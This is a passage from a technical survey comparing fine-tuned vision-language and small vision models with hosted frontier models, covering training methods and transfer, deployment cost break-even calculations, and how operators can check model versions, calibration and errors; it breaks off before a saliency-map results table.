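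The large lead in locating objects comes from a single model, RSThinker, whose developers reported the score themselves. The next-best remote-sensing VLM, SkySenseGPT, located 60.8% of the objects, about the same as the best general model. When Ma and colleagues ran two other remote-sensing VLMs on this benchmark, Geo-R1 located 35.6% and ZoomEarth 34.6%, while the general Qwen3-VL located 57.8%. Training a model on a field can evidently make it very accurate at locating objects, but often hasn't. Frontier models aren't a safe substitute, since GPT-6 Astra did badly at locating described objects in aerial images in Rasheed and colleagues' tests.

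The age of the underlying general model may matter more than the specialised training. GeoChat, a remote-sensing VLM based on the design of LLaVA-1.5, scored 37.2 on LHRS-Bench, while LLaVA-1.5 scored 36.9. ZoomEarth, built on the much newer Qwen2.5-VL, scored 64.1. Specialised models take time to build, so by the time a team downloads one, the general model it was built on may be two generations old. A team with labelled images should therefore try tuning a current general VLM before settling on an older specialised one.

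Adding a single example to the prompt raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 56.7% to 72.4% on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images in which each pixel covers ten metres of ground.

### Copying answers or rewarding them

Supervised fine-tuning uses pairs of questions and labelled answers. Write x for the image and question, and y₁, y₂ and so on for the words of the labelled answer. Training adjusts the weights to reduce

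L = −Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where π is the probability that the model gives to each word, given the words before it. Every labelled example contributes, whether the model already answers it correctly or has no idea.

In reinforcement learning, the model answers the question itself, and a program compares the answer with the label and returns a reward, such as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A popular version called GRPO has the model answer each question several times and gives each answer a score

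A = (r − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

where r is the answer's reward. Training then makes answers with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If two out of eight answers are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are right, or all eight are wrong, every A is zero and the model learns nothing from that image. The labels are the same as in supervised fine-tuning, but generating all those answers takes much more computing.

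*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on Llama-3.2-Vision, an 11-billion-parameter VLM. In one task, a card game, the model received a picture of four cards and had to write an equation that used each number once and came to 24. It trained on black suits and was tested on red ones. In the other task, the model had to follow written directions through street photographs by recognising landmarks. It trained on routes in New York and was tested on routes in cities around the world. Both methods started from the same lightly tuned model and used the same amount of computing.

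| Test | Before | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cards | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| Routes in cities worldwide | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

Supervised fine-tuning made the model worse in both new settings, and reinforcement learning made it much better. The previous best system on the navigation test had scored 44.0%.

The navigation percentages are consistent with a test of only 18 routes, with 3, 2 and 14 successes. If so, the model completed just one fewer route after supervised fine-tuning, but the gain from reinforcement learning is still far too large to be due to chance.

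The card result has a bigger problem, which is that supervised fine-tuning also did poorly on the black cards. Ten more runs with other learning rates and other trainable parts of the model didn't fix this. The red-card test therefore compares a method that worked with one that had already failed, so it is weak evidence about transfer. Chu and colleagues suspect that supervised training fitted the model mostly to the long written reasoning in its examples and too little to the few words that name the cards. The model's accuracy at reading the cards fell as supervised training went on and rose with reinforcement learning. A label such as "tomato, bacterial spot" involves no long reasoning, so a crop classifier might not have this problem.

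Reinforcement learning also needed some supervised fine-tuning first. In a text-only version of the card game, no run improved without it, because the untuned model gave rambling responses in which the program couldn't find an answer to reward. But when supervised fine-tuning had heavily overtrained the model, reinforcement learning could not restore its performance under changed rules.

### The effect of hard examples

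If a GRPO-trained model learns nothing from an image on which all its answers are wrong, then reinforcement learning in effect filters the training data. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (Lu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) proposes that this filtering, rather than the reward itself, explains the advantage of reinforcement learning over supervised fine-tuning in unfamiliar settings.

They tested the idea on Qwen2.5-VL, using 10,000 photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. The model trained briefly on 400 examples, then answered every training question eight times. They called an image easy if all eight answers were right, hard if all were wrong, and medium otherwise. They ran short supervised training on equal numbers of each, followed by full-length training on the whole set. ImageNet-R consists of drawings, sculptures and other renditions, and ImageNet-A of photographs that earlier classifiers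 got wrong. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Training | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 78.3% | 57.3% | 41.1% |
| Short, easy images only | 79.2% | 59.4% | 42.2% |
| Short, medium images only | 85.5% | 58.7% | 42.5% |
| Short, hard images only | 85.3% | 43.3% | 34.9% |
| Full, supervised, all images | 93.7% | 49.6% | 39.1% |
| Full, reinforcement learning, all images | 90.8% | 51.4% | 43.7% |
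| Full, supervised, hard images removed | 91.4% | 55.9% | 44.6% |

Training on hard images improved accuracy on ordinary photographs about as much as training on medium ones, but it lowered accuracy on renditions by 14 points. Full-length supervised fine-tuning without the hard images did better than reinforcement learning on both unfamiliar sets. Across those two sets and two unfamiliar sets for locating objects, the average score was 57.6% for ordinary supervised fine-tuning, 59.5% for reinforcement learning and 61.1% for supervised fine-tuning without hard images. (The paper prints 62.1% for the last, but its four scores average 61.1%.) On the ImageNet task, filtering and training together took about a fifth as long as reinforcement learning.

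Only 13.5% of the images were hard, but they changed the weights more at each step than the others did. This fits the earlier account of how fine-tuning distorts features.

Some of the hard images may have had wrong labels. Lu and colleagues counted an answer as right only if it matched ImageNet's label exactly, and Kisel and colleagues found that the original label was wrong or incomplete for roughly a tenth of the ImageNet images they had relabelled. A laboratory that tries this filter should look through the hard images before discarding them. It should remove or relabel the mislabelled ones, but others may be early or unusual cases of a disease, which the laboratory needs the model to recognise.

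The method also requires a model that can already do part of the task. If a farm's labels are codes for local plant varieties, an untuned VLM will get every one wrong, so the filter would remove the whole training set and reinforcement learning would have no correct answers to reward. The farm would first need to teach the model the codes through supervised fine-tuning.

All three full-length methods lowered the starting model's score of 57.3% on renditions. Reinforcement learning lowered it by 6 points, and supervised fine-tuning without hard images lowered it by about 1. Part of a fine-tuned VLM's apparent failure to transfer is therefore the loss of an ability it had before fine-tuning.

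### A robot arm in new surroundings

Some of the most detailed results on reinforcement learning come from robotics. In *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained OpenVLA, a VLM that outputs robot arm movements, to pick up an object and put it on a plate in a simulator. The supervised version learned by copying 16,000 demonstrations from a motion-planning program. The reinforcement learning version practised on its own and got a small reward for holding the right object and a larger one for placing it. Both trained with 16 different table surfaces. "Retained" is the success rate in the new condition as a share of the success rate in training conditions.

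| New condition | Supervised | Reinforcement | Supervised, retained | Reinforcement, retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.1% | 93.8% | – | – |
| New table surface | 71.9% | 84.4% | 92% | 90% |
| Strong texture over the objects and arm | 55.7% | 63.0% | 71% | 67% |
| Strong texture over the whole image | 50.5% | 66.7% | 65% | 71% |
| New objects | 45.3% | 71.4% | 58% | 76% |
| New starting position of the arm | 33.9% | 79.7% | 43% | 85% |

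Liu and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning gave no extra robustness to visual changes, and both methods did retain a similar share of their original success rate in the three visual conditions. The model trained by reinforcement learning still succeeded more often in all three, because it was better at the task to begin with. AdaLoop's results on visual puzzles were similar: a better model scored higher in both settings without closing the gap between the two settings. Liu and colleagues suggest that neither method adds visual robustness beyond what the variety of tables in the training images provides.

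The big advantages appeared when the arm started in a new position or the objects were new. A robot that practises by itself drops things and has to try again, so it learns to recover. The planner's demonstrations contained no such mistakes, and the supervised version tended to carry on without correcting its own. Learning to recover may also explain the navigation result, since one wrong turn spoils the rest of the route. It would be of little use to a model that labels one photograph at a time, because that model takes no sequence of actions.

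Lu and colleagues' tests are therefore the more relevant evidence for single images. In unfamiliar settings, reinforcement learning beat supervised fine-tuning by just under 2 points on average, for both the 3-billion and the 7-billion-parameter model. Laboratories have gained much more by adding training images from a second site.

### Losing other abilities

An organisation that fine-tunes a VLM to answer one narrow question may not mind if the model gets worse at reading charts. But it probably still relies on some of the model's original abilities, such as following a reworded instruction or answering in the requested form.

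GeoLLaVA-8K, a VLM tuned on questions about very large satellite images, did well on XLRS-Bench, a benchmark of such images, scoring 51.5. On LHRS-Bench it scored 35.1, while LLaVA-1.6, a general VLM from the same family, scored 44.3. When Ma and colleagues asked GeoLLaVA-8K for the coordinates of a swimming pool, it output "A", as if the question were multiple choice.

Chu and colleagues measured a similar loss in the navigation task. The model trained with compass directions as its possible moves, but the test prompt used "left" and "right" instead. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the share of correct steps under the new rule from 35.7% to 2.5%, whereas reinforcement learning raised it from 35.7% to 45.0%.

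LoRA limits the damage because the user can switch the correction off to get the original model back. It may also do less harm while switched on. When Lu and colleagues trained all of the 7-billion-parameter model's weights on ImageNet photographs, it scored 28.4% on renditions, compared with 49.6% when they used LoRA. The best learning rate may differ between the two methods, so the gap could be smaller if each rate were carefully tuned. In their short run on easy images, LoRA left accuracy on both unfamiliar sets intact, though the model also learned little.

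Training on one task can also improve another. Sachdeva, Uppal and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Transfer in Vision-Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL with LoRA on 13 perception tasks, one at a time, and tested each version on the others. The tasks included counting, judging which of two points is closer to the camera, and recognising art styles. Raw gains are hard to compare across such different tasks, so the team defined a Perfection Gap Factor for the effect of training on task i on performance at task j:

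PGF = (accuracy on j after training on i − accuracy on j before) / (highest possible accuracy on j − accuracy on j before)

If the highest possible accuracy is 95%, a rise from 90% to 93% gives a factor of 0.60, because it closes three of the five remaining points. A rise from 40% to 50% gives only 0.18. The factor can't go above 1, but it can fall far below −1. With a ceiling of 99%, a drop from 98% to 95% gives −3, so a few small losses on tasks where accuracy was already near the ceiling can dominate an average.

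To rate a training task overall, Sachdeva and colleagues average the positive factors and multiply the average by 1 − e^(−p/N), where p is the number of tasks that improved and N is the number tested. With 13 tasks tested, the multiplier is 0.21 if three improved and 0.54 if ten did, so it favours training that improves many tasks. They rate harm separately in the same way.

Training on basic tasks, such as judging depth, comparing how light or dark two surfaces are, and matching the same point in two pictures, helped other tasks the most. These basic tasks also gained the most from training on other tasks. Helpful effects grew with model size, from 3 to 7 to 32 billion parameters, but harmful effects showed no consistent trend, so a team can't count on a larger starting model to reduce forgetting.

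### Locating, naming and refusing crop diseases

A fine-tuned model can also keep one part of a task and lose another. Alshehhi, Han and Anwer (*AgroGround*, 2026) separated three abilities that a grower would want together: marking where the damage is, naming the disease, and refusing to mark anything when the disease is absent. They fine-tuned Qwen3-VL models with LoRA on about 636,000 examples with boxes drawn by software, and tested them on 1,478 human-checked images.

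The first version learned only to locate a disease named in the question. Its accuracy at picking the right name from four options fell from 51.7% to 29.2%, just above the 25% expected from guessing, and it came to strongly prefer the first name on the list. The team then kept the same images and boxes but rewrote half the questions so that the model had to choose among four names before drawing the boxes. Naming accuracy rose to 72.7%, and the boxes were about as good as before. The images already contained the information needed to name diseases, but the first set of questions never required the model to use it.

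Refusal was just as specific. After training with pictures of healthy plants, the model correctly drew no boxes on 94.1% of healthy images. But when a question about a diseased plant named the wrong disease, the model refused only 28.6% of the time and drew boxes in the other cases. A plant pathologist checked a sample and agreed in 82% of cases that the named disease wasn't visible, so some of the apparent errors may have been reasonable answers, but far too few to explain the low refusal rate.

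Reinforcement learning raised the F1 for locating damage by roughly 0.04 over the version it started from, but it also used larger images and more pictures with many lesions. Further supervised training with the same changes achieved most of that gain. The difference due to reinforcement learning itself was 0.014, and it came with lower scores for naming and refusal.

When Alshehhi and colleagues tested on source datasets left out of training, the improvements in locating damage and recognising healthy plants largely carried over, but those in naming diseases and rejecting wrong names largely did not. Damage probably looks much the same across datasets, whereas a disease's name depends on finer details and on how each dataset's creators labelled it. On four outside benchmarks, the benefit of tuning varied with the domain and the task.

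A small experiment suggests that careful labelling can partly make up for training on images from a different source than the test images. The team trained one version on 9,120 expert-outlined examples from PlantSeg, a separate collection, and another on the same number of automatically boxed examples from the sources that supplied the test images. Their F1 scores for locating damage were almost the same, at 0.375 with the expert outlines and 0.371 with the automatic boxes. Training on the full set of automatic boxes raised the F1 to 0.425.

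## What each kind of model costs to run, label and retrain

Most of the cost of a small trained model comes before it is used. People have to label images, an engineer has to train the model, and the organisation has to buy or rent a computer to run it. Images from a second site often improve transfer more than a better training method does, but they add to the labelling cost. Once the model is running, each image costs almost nothing. With a frontier model, the organisation can start the same day but pays the provider for every image.

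*When Does Supervised Training Pay Off?* (Al-Hamadani, 2025) gives typical prices. A labelling company charges $0.10 to $0.50 to draw a box around an object, or at least $1.00 if a radiologist has to draw it. A graphics processor (GPU) for training rents for about $2 an hour, and a small computer that can run a detector on site costs about $500.

Some costs are the same for both kinds of model. Both need monitoring, as well as a labelled test set at every new site. If a person checks one image in a hundred at $0.36 per check, monitoring adds $0.0036 per image. That is 90 times the $0.00004 per image that Al-Hamadani estimates for running a small detector. Shared costs don't change which model is cheaper, but they can make the difference a much smaller share of the total.

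### The break-even volume

The break-even volume is the number of images at which the two options have cost the same:

N = F / (p − q)

F is the fixed cost of the small model, p is the frontier model's price per image, and q is the cost of running the small model on one image. The small model becomes cheaper than the frontier model once the number of images exceeds N.

Al-Hamadani's main example is a detector for 100 kinds of object, with 100 training images of each and three boxes per image. At $0.30 a box, plus 20% for checking and fees, the 30,000 boxes cost $10,800. Training adds $316 and hardware $500, so F is $11,616. With p at $0.00025 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and q at $0.00004,

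N = 11,616 / (0.00025 − 0.00004) ≈ 55.3 million images

An organisation would have to process about 151,500 images a day for a year to reach that. The study also tested the models on 5,000 images from COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs.

| | YOLOv8m | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, 50% overlap with the true box | 91.2% | 68.5% | 71.3% |
| Accuracy, 70% overlap with the true box | 84.8% | 51.2% | 54.8% |
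| Accuracy on small objects | 76.3% | 41.8% | 44.2% |
| Time per image | 9.1 ms | 289.7 ms | 312.4 ms |
| Break-even volume against YOLO | – | 55.3 million | 1.2 million |

YOLO was about 32 times as fast as Gemini. For a camera over a conveyor belt, that can be reason enough to choose YOLO, whatever the prices. Speed matters much less for a day's worth of wildlife photographs, because a user can send many requests to a provider at once.

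The break-even figure of 55 million is unreliable, even as a historical estimate, because it includes the price of only 30,000 labelled boxes, while the YOLO network that scored 91.2% was trained on 860,001. At the same rate, those would cost about $310,000, and the break-even volume would be nearly 1.5 billion. A company could start from the free pretrained network and add its own 30,000 boxes, but the study didn't measure how accurate that would be.

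The paper's other calculations have problems too. Its table of total costs implies that YOLO costs at least $0.00035 per image to run, which is more than Gemini's price, so YOLO would never break even. The paper gives GPT-4's cost per correct detection as $0.00135, about a tenth of the figure calculated from that model's price and accuracy. It also dates the tests to October 2024, before Gemini 2.5 Flash came out. The formula is still sound, and readers can use it with better numbers.

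The formula does leave out the cost of mistakes. If a mistake costs c to put right, and the frontier model makes mistakes on a share e_F of images and the small model on a share e_S, then

N = F / [(p − q) + c(e_F − e_S)]

Gemini made about 23 more mistakes per hundred than YOLO. If each mistake costs one cent, the break-even volume falls from 55.3 million to 4.7 million, and at ten cents it falls to about 507,000. With cheap models, errors quickly cost more than the model itself. At a new site, the small model's error rate may rise above the frontier model's, and the cost of errors would then favour the frontier model.

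### The same detector at late-2026 prices

Providers charge by the token for images as well as text. Anthropic counts one token for each patch of 28 × 28 pixels, or 1,369 for a 1,024 × 1,024 image. OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator* gives 1,229 for the same size. A short prompt brings the input to roughly 1,500 tokens.

Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. The input therefore costs $0.006 per image. A one-word answer adds almost nothing, but Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* includes reasoning in the price of output, as do other providers. An image costs $0.016 on Opus 5.5 with 500 tokens of reasoning and $0.106 with 5,000.

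The table keeps Al-Hamadani's figures of $11,616 and $0.00004 and changes only the frontier-model price. It assumes 1,500 input tokens for every model. The GPT-6 prices come from OpenAI, and the Fable price comes from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

| Model | Input / output price per million tokens | Break-even, 10 output tokens | Break-even, 500 output tokens | Break-even, 5,000 output tokens |
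|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | 101 million | 32 million | 4.5 million |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 / $10 | 3.8 million | 1.5 million | 219,000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 Argon | $4 / $20 | 1.9 million | 728,000 | 110,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | 940,000 | 363,000 | 55,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | 751,000 | 291,000 | 44,000 |

A small model breaks even with a large one after anywhere from 44,000 to 101 million images, so no single figure is a useful guide. The break-even point is still near the old figure of 55 million only for Luna. Against Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Opus 5.5, which produced the strong visual results of 2026, a small model pays for itself after somewhere between tens of thousands and two million images.

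Reasoning length changes the result for Opus 5.5 by a factor of 17. A user can ask for shorter reasoning, but the model may then be less accurate than in published tests. Han and colleagues, for example, tested frontier models on VisRO at their highest reasoning settings. But Rasheed and colleagues found that longer answers aren't always better. In *What Matters when Building Vision Language Models for Product Image Analysis?*, Trabelsi, Zontak and colleagues asked models whether a product's features were visible in its photograph. Gemini Pro and two versions of LLaVA all did worse when they had to give a reason before answering yes or no. Those models are old, but an organisation can cheaply test whether the same happens on its own images.

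Labelled examples in the prompt add to the cost because the user resends them with every image. Four example images add about 5,500 tokens, or $0.022 for each new image on Opus 5.5, which is more than the question itself costs with 500 tokens of reasoning. If the provider caches the examples, rereading them costs about $0.001. In Trabelsi and colleagues' tests, four examples improved Gemini's average score on questions about products by 12%, but a fine-tuned LLaVA with a 7-billion-parameter language model still did better.

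All three providers charge half price for batches of requests that can wait until the provider has spare capacity. This discount roughly doubles the break-even volumes.

A fine-tuned VLM falls between the two options in running cost. It needs a bigger GPU than YOLO does, but at $2 an hour and one image a second, q would be about $0.0006, a small fraction of the price of Opus 5.5. This assumes the GPU stays busy. Renting it all year costs $17,520 whether it processes thirty million images or thirty thousand, so a laboratory with little work should rent it for a few hours at a time.

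Fine-tuning a provider's own model would avoid the need for hardware, but this option is becoming less available. OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning service and no longer accepts new users. Existing fine-tuned models will run only until OpenAI retires their base models. A laboratory with its own copy of an open-weight model doesn't have this problem.

### Falling prices and long payback periods

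List prices rise and fall. Gemini 4 Argon doubled in price on December 1, 2026, when a promotion ended, which halved its break-even volumes. Google Cloud will double the price of Gemini 3.8 Flash on January 1, 2027 for the same reason. *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on OpenAI's forum, records an 80% cut in the price of GPT-5.6 Luna in the summer of 2026.

Over the longer term, the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year, according to a September 2026 estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Buying a small model that takes years to pay for itself is therefore risky, because the large-model bills it saves would have shrunk anyway.

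A little calculus shows how strong the effect is. Suppose an organisation sends V images a year and always switches to the cheapest model that is accurate enough. After t years it pays p × 13^(−t) per image. All its bills from now on, however long it continues, add up to

pV / ln 13 ≈ 0.39 pV

That is less than five months of spending at today's price, so a small model that can't recover its cost within five months at that price will never do so through lower bills.

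A business that sends 5,000 images a day to Opus 5.5, with 500 tokens of reasoning each, pays $80 a day. If prices stay the same, a small model costing $11,616 would pay for itself in 146 days. If prices fall 13-fold a year, the business's future Opus bills would total about $11,400, so the small model would never pay for itself. At 10,000 images a day, it would pay for itself in 73 days if prices stay the same and about 102 days if they fall.

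This rule is only a rough guide. Epoch AI's estimate comes from benchmark scores in general, and one of its main examples is a science test, not a set of microscope images. The price of a given accuracy can't fall if no frontier model has reached that accuracy yet, as in much of pathology. Each switch to a cheaper model also requires another round of testing. And a small model may be worth its price because it is faster, makes fewer mistakes, or keeps patients' images inside the hospital.

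The price of labels hasn't followed the same trend. According to Al-Hamadani, labelling a bounding box has cost $0.10 to $0.50 for about a decade. So the human labour in F is becoming the main cost of a small model.

### More than one site

Poor transfer adds to the bill. If a small model needs retraining at every new site, and each site after the first costs R, the break-even volume for k sites together is

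N = [F + (k − 1)R] / (p − q)

If a new site needs a tenth of the original labels, plus another training run and another computer, R is $1,896. For ten sites, using Opus 5.5 with 500 tokens of reasoning, N is then 1.8 million images, or about 180,000 per site, compared with 728,000 for a single site. If every site needs the full set of labels again, N is 7.3 million, and the cost per site doesn't fall.

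The number of images each site processes matters more than the number of sites. Adding a site is worthwhile if it will process more than R / (p − q) images, which is about 119,000 here. A clinic with 20,000 images to check should use the frontier model, or the existing small model if it works there without retraining. If the small model transfers in this way, the clinic saves $1,396 in labels and training but still has to buy the computer.

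Prompting at a new site may also require someone to rewrite the instructions or replace the examples, but this usually takes hours, compared with weeks for labelling.

### Retraining where the model will work

Jeon and colleagues question the assumption behind all this, that a model has to work in places missing from its training data. They argue that ecologists mostly want consistently accurate results from one camera in one place, and have a growing collection of images from that camera.

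Ordinary fine-tuning on a camera trap's past images made BioCLIP 2 less accurate at all 20 traps where it was tried. At one trap, balanced accuracy fell from 66.0% to 11.4%. A better method, which adjusted far fewer weights and gave more importance to rare species during training, raised average accuracy, but the gains were very uneven.

| Camera traps | Before retraining | After careful retraining | Average change |
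|---|---|---|---|
| Ten where BioCLIP 2 started best | 85.9% | 85.9% | +0.1 points |
| Ten where BioCLIP 2 started worst | 65.8% | 78.5% | +12.6 points |

Retraining did not help at the camera traps where the model already worked well, and at some of them it made the model worse. An organisation with many cameras should therefore label a small test set for each one and focus retraining on those where the model performs worst. Transfer also matters at a single fixed camera, because a model trained on spring images still has to work on summer ones.

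Retraining a model for a region instead of a single camera can be very cheap. In *Standing on Open Shoulders*, Fergus (2026) fine-tuned DeepFaune, an open classifier for European wildlife, on 42,719 cropped images of 28 British classes. The fine-tuned model correctly classified 88.8% of 20,212 photographs from a citizen-science project, compared with 56.5% for the latest DeepFaune and 59.0% for SpeciesNet.

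Most of that lead over DeepFaune came from the regional model's finer labels. DeepFaune has a single label for squirrels, while British conservationists need to tell native reds from invasive greys. When Fergus scored both models on DeepFaune's coarser labels, DeepFaune came out ahead, 91.4% to 88.8%, although the difference wasn't significant once the test allowed for variation between contributors. The regional model had learned the distinctions that people there needed, which is a good reason to retrain, but it hadn't become better at recognising animals in general.

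Training on a tenth of the images, about 150 per class, gave similar accuracy on these photographs and took about 22 minutes per run on a single GPU. Labelling those 4,270 images at $0.36 each would cost roughly $1,500, and the GPU time would cost less than a dollar. If we add Al-Hamadani's figures for engineering and hardware, the fine-tuned model breaks even with Opus 5.5 using 500 tokens of reasoning at about 146,000 images. This comparison covers only price, because Fergus's test included no frontier model.

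The low cost depends on others having paid to train the base model. Of the changes Fergus tested, switching to a newer base model brought the largest like-for-like gain on the main test set, and a small team could never have trained that model itself.

Singh, Garjani and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodality as Supervision*, use no labels from the site. In their "test-space training", a device such as a household robot records images and other measurements, such as depth, as it moves through one building. A network learns to predict some of these data from the rest, so the recordings supply the right answers. They then fine-tune the network for a task, such as outlining objects, on a small labelled set from other buildings, and test it in the original building.

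Using only the device's own sensors, the network closed almost half the performance gap between no pretraining and full supervision, but it performed worse than DINOv2, a general vision network. When the team also trained it to predict the features that CLIP and other large networks produce for the same images, it outperformed the general networks in that building, including the ones it had learned from.

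With this method, each site pays for computing instead of labelling. Training on ordinary images alone worked less well, so the method suits a robot, or perhaps a barn with fixed cameras, better than a laboratory with one microscope. Some transfer is still necessary because the task labels come from other buildings.

### A frontier model as the labeller

Singh and colleagues' network learned from the features of larger networks. It is simpler to have a large model label the organisation's images and then train a small model on those labels. Labelling 10,000 images with Opus 5.5 would cost $80 at batch prices, with 500 tokens of reasoning per image. If these labels replaced the $10,800 of human labels in Al-Hamadani's example, F would fall to $896 and the break-even volume to about 56,000 images.

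When a small model is trained on a frontier model's labels, random labelling errors partly cancel out over thousands of images, but the small model learns the consistent ones, such as always mistaking one type of cell for another. A frontier model that does badly on pathology therefore can't provide the labels to train a good pathology model. Where a frontier model's labels are good, the main gain is a lower price per image, not higher accuracy. People still have to label the test set, because the frontier model's labels would hide the mistakes both models make.

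Results with automatic labels are encouraging but confounded. In Alshehhi and colleagues' crop tests, automatic boxes did about as well as expert outlines, but the boxes had an advantage because they came from the same sources as the test images.

### Passing on the hard images

The two models can also share the work. The small model looks at every image and sends the ones it is unsure about to the frontier model. If it passes on a share u, the expected cost per image is

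C = q + up

With u at 10% and Opus 5.5 at $0.016, C is $0.0016, about a tenth of the price of sending everything. Counting mistakes at a cost of c each gives

C = q + up + c[(1 − u)e_kept + u·e_passed]

where e_kept is the small model's error rate on the images it keeps and e_passed is the frontier model's on the images it receives. The scheme saves money only if the small model's doubts fall on the images it would get wrong. A model that is confidently wrong at a new site keeps its mistakes to itself.

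On African camera-trap images, SpeciesNet named a species 57% of the time, and about 93% of those answers were correct. Sending the other 43% of images to the frontier model would cost about $0.007 per image. The frontier model would have to get 86% of them right for the pair to match the 90.1% accuracy of the best system in that test. That would be difficult, because those are probably the harder images. The 86% figure is calculated from SpeciesNet's measured results, not from a test of the two models together.

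Al-Hamadani recommends the opposite order for medical images, with Gemini screening them all cheaply and YOLO checking the suspicious ones. Al-Hamadani says this would cut labelling by 70%, but didn't build or test such a system. The order is risky because YOLO can't find a tumour in an image Gemini didn't pass on. If Gemini flagged 68.5% of tumours and YOLO confirmed 91.2% of those, matching their COCO scores, the pair would find only 62%. Lowering the threshold for flagging would help, but it would send more images to YOLO.

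Ge and Qiu measured a combination in which the frontier model was in charge. Opus 5.5 gained 7 points by querying their small pathology model. This arrangement improves accuracy but doesn't save money, because the organisation pays for both models on every question.

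## What operators can check and control

Somebody has to know which of a small model's answers to doubt, whether a frontier model or a person checks them. Oversight here means that the people responsible for a model can know which model is running, notice when it is wrong, and intervene. Holding the weights makes it much easier to know which model is running, but neither a small trained model nor a frontier model reliably flags its own mistakes.

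### Which model is running

An operator that holds a model's weights has a file that doesn't change until somebody replaces it. Its staff can calculate a checksum, a short code that changes if any part of the file does, and compare it with the one recorded when they tested the model. They can also run the model on site, so the images never have to leave the building. This applies to both fine-tuned open-weight VLMs and specialist networks.

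The same weights can still give slightly different answers on another computer. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) found that tiny differences in arithmetic between two computing environments changed 0.18% of one network's decisions. Operators should therefore also record the software version, how they prepare images and, for a VLM, the exact prompt.

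The provider of a hosted model controls its weights. Providers usually sell dated versions, which customers can keep using until the provider retires them. In 2025, Anthropic promised at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model. Answers can also get worse without any change to the model. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that three infrastructure bugs had lowered the quality of some of Claude's answers for several weeks.

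Images sent to a provider also fall under its data policy. In 2025, OpenAI by default didn't train on data from its paid interface, but kept it for up to 30 days to check for abuse. Such terms change, so a hospital that depends on them should write them into its contract.

Operators can detect unannounced changes to a hosted model by sending it the same labelled images every week. Some answers will differ even if the model hasn't changed, since VLMs often answer differently from run to run. If 10% of answers normally differ between two runs, a set of 400 images would produce about 40 changed answers, and chance alone would rarely take the number below 28 or above 52. Sixty changes in one week would be a good reason to investigate. On Claude Opus 5.5, with 500 tokens of reasoning per image, the check would cost about $6.40 a week.

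### Calibration and abstention

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right. Of all the answers to which it gives a probability of 80%, about 80% should be correct. The expected calibration error measures the average gap. It sorts answers into groups with similar probabilities and calculates

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in group b and n is the total. If a model gives half its answers a probability of 95% and gets 80% of them right, and gives the other half 65% and gets 60% right, the error is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.10.

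Calibration can fail at a new site if the disease is more or less common there, even if images of diseased and healthy patients look the same as they did at the original site. Suppose a model trained at a clinic where half the patients had the disease gives an X-ray an 80% probability of disease, or odds of 4 to 1. At a clinic where a tenth of patients have the disease, the starting odds are 1 to 9 instead of 1 to 1, so the correct odds are 4 to 9, a probability of about 31%. An operator who knows how common the disease is at the new clinic can make this correction, but no such formula corrects for a new scanner.

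Abstention means that a model gives no answer when its confidence is below a threshold, and a person judges the image instead. Chapagai and colleagues' study shows that a threshold that works at the site where it was set may be wrong elsewhere. They trained a convolutional network (DenseNet-121) and a vision transformer on chest X-rays from the NIH, then tested both on 25,554 X-rays from the NIH, Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 decisions, covering up to 12 possible findings per X-ray.

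DenseNet ranked Stanford's X-rays fairly well for edema (fluid in the lungs), with an AUROC of 0.83. But at the threshold chosen on NIH images, it detected only 0.8% of edema cases at Stanford (one in 121), compared with 42.4% at the NIH. AUROC can stay high even when nearly all the scores fall below the threshold. Detection of some other findings improved at the new hospitals, so an operator couldn't have predicted the direction of the change.

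Confidence, measured by how far a score was from the threshold, was still the best sign of an error that the team tested. Keeping only the more confident half of DenseNet's positive findings in Hanoi reduced the share of false ones from 56.6% to 42.1%. This is an improvement, but a radiologist would have to review the other half, and many of the findings kept would still be false.

VLMs can be badly overconfident. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked open-weight models yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. Calibration error was 0.25 to 0.51 for the systems built on language models, compared with 0.14 for a linear probe on a frozen X-ray encoder. Across the systems, average confidence in wrong answers ranged from 81% to 98%.

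With a frontier model, the operator may not be able to see the probabilities. The operator can instead prompt it for a confidence score, or repeat the same question several times and count how often the answers agree, which multiplies the price. Either number needs checking against local labels, because a model can make the same mistake every time.

### Heatmaps on chest X-rays

A saliency map is a heatmap of the parts of an image that contributed most to a model's output. Chapagai and colleagues tested whether these maps could help a reviewer catch mistakes at a new hospital by showing when the model had relied on the wrong part of the image.

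They used software to outline the chest in each X-ray and gave each heatmap a score:

E = (share of the heat inside the chest) / (share of the image that the chest covers)

If the chest covers 60% of the image and contains 90% of the heat, E is 1.5. An evenly spread heatmap scores 1. The team then checked whether correct positive findings had higher scores than false ones. The table gives AUROC for DenseNet, where 0.5 means the score separates correct findings from false ones no better than chance. The last column shows the effect of adding the heatmap score to a confidence-based error detector that the team had fitted on NIH images.

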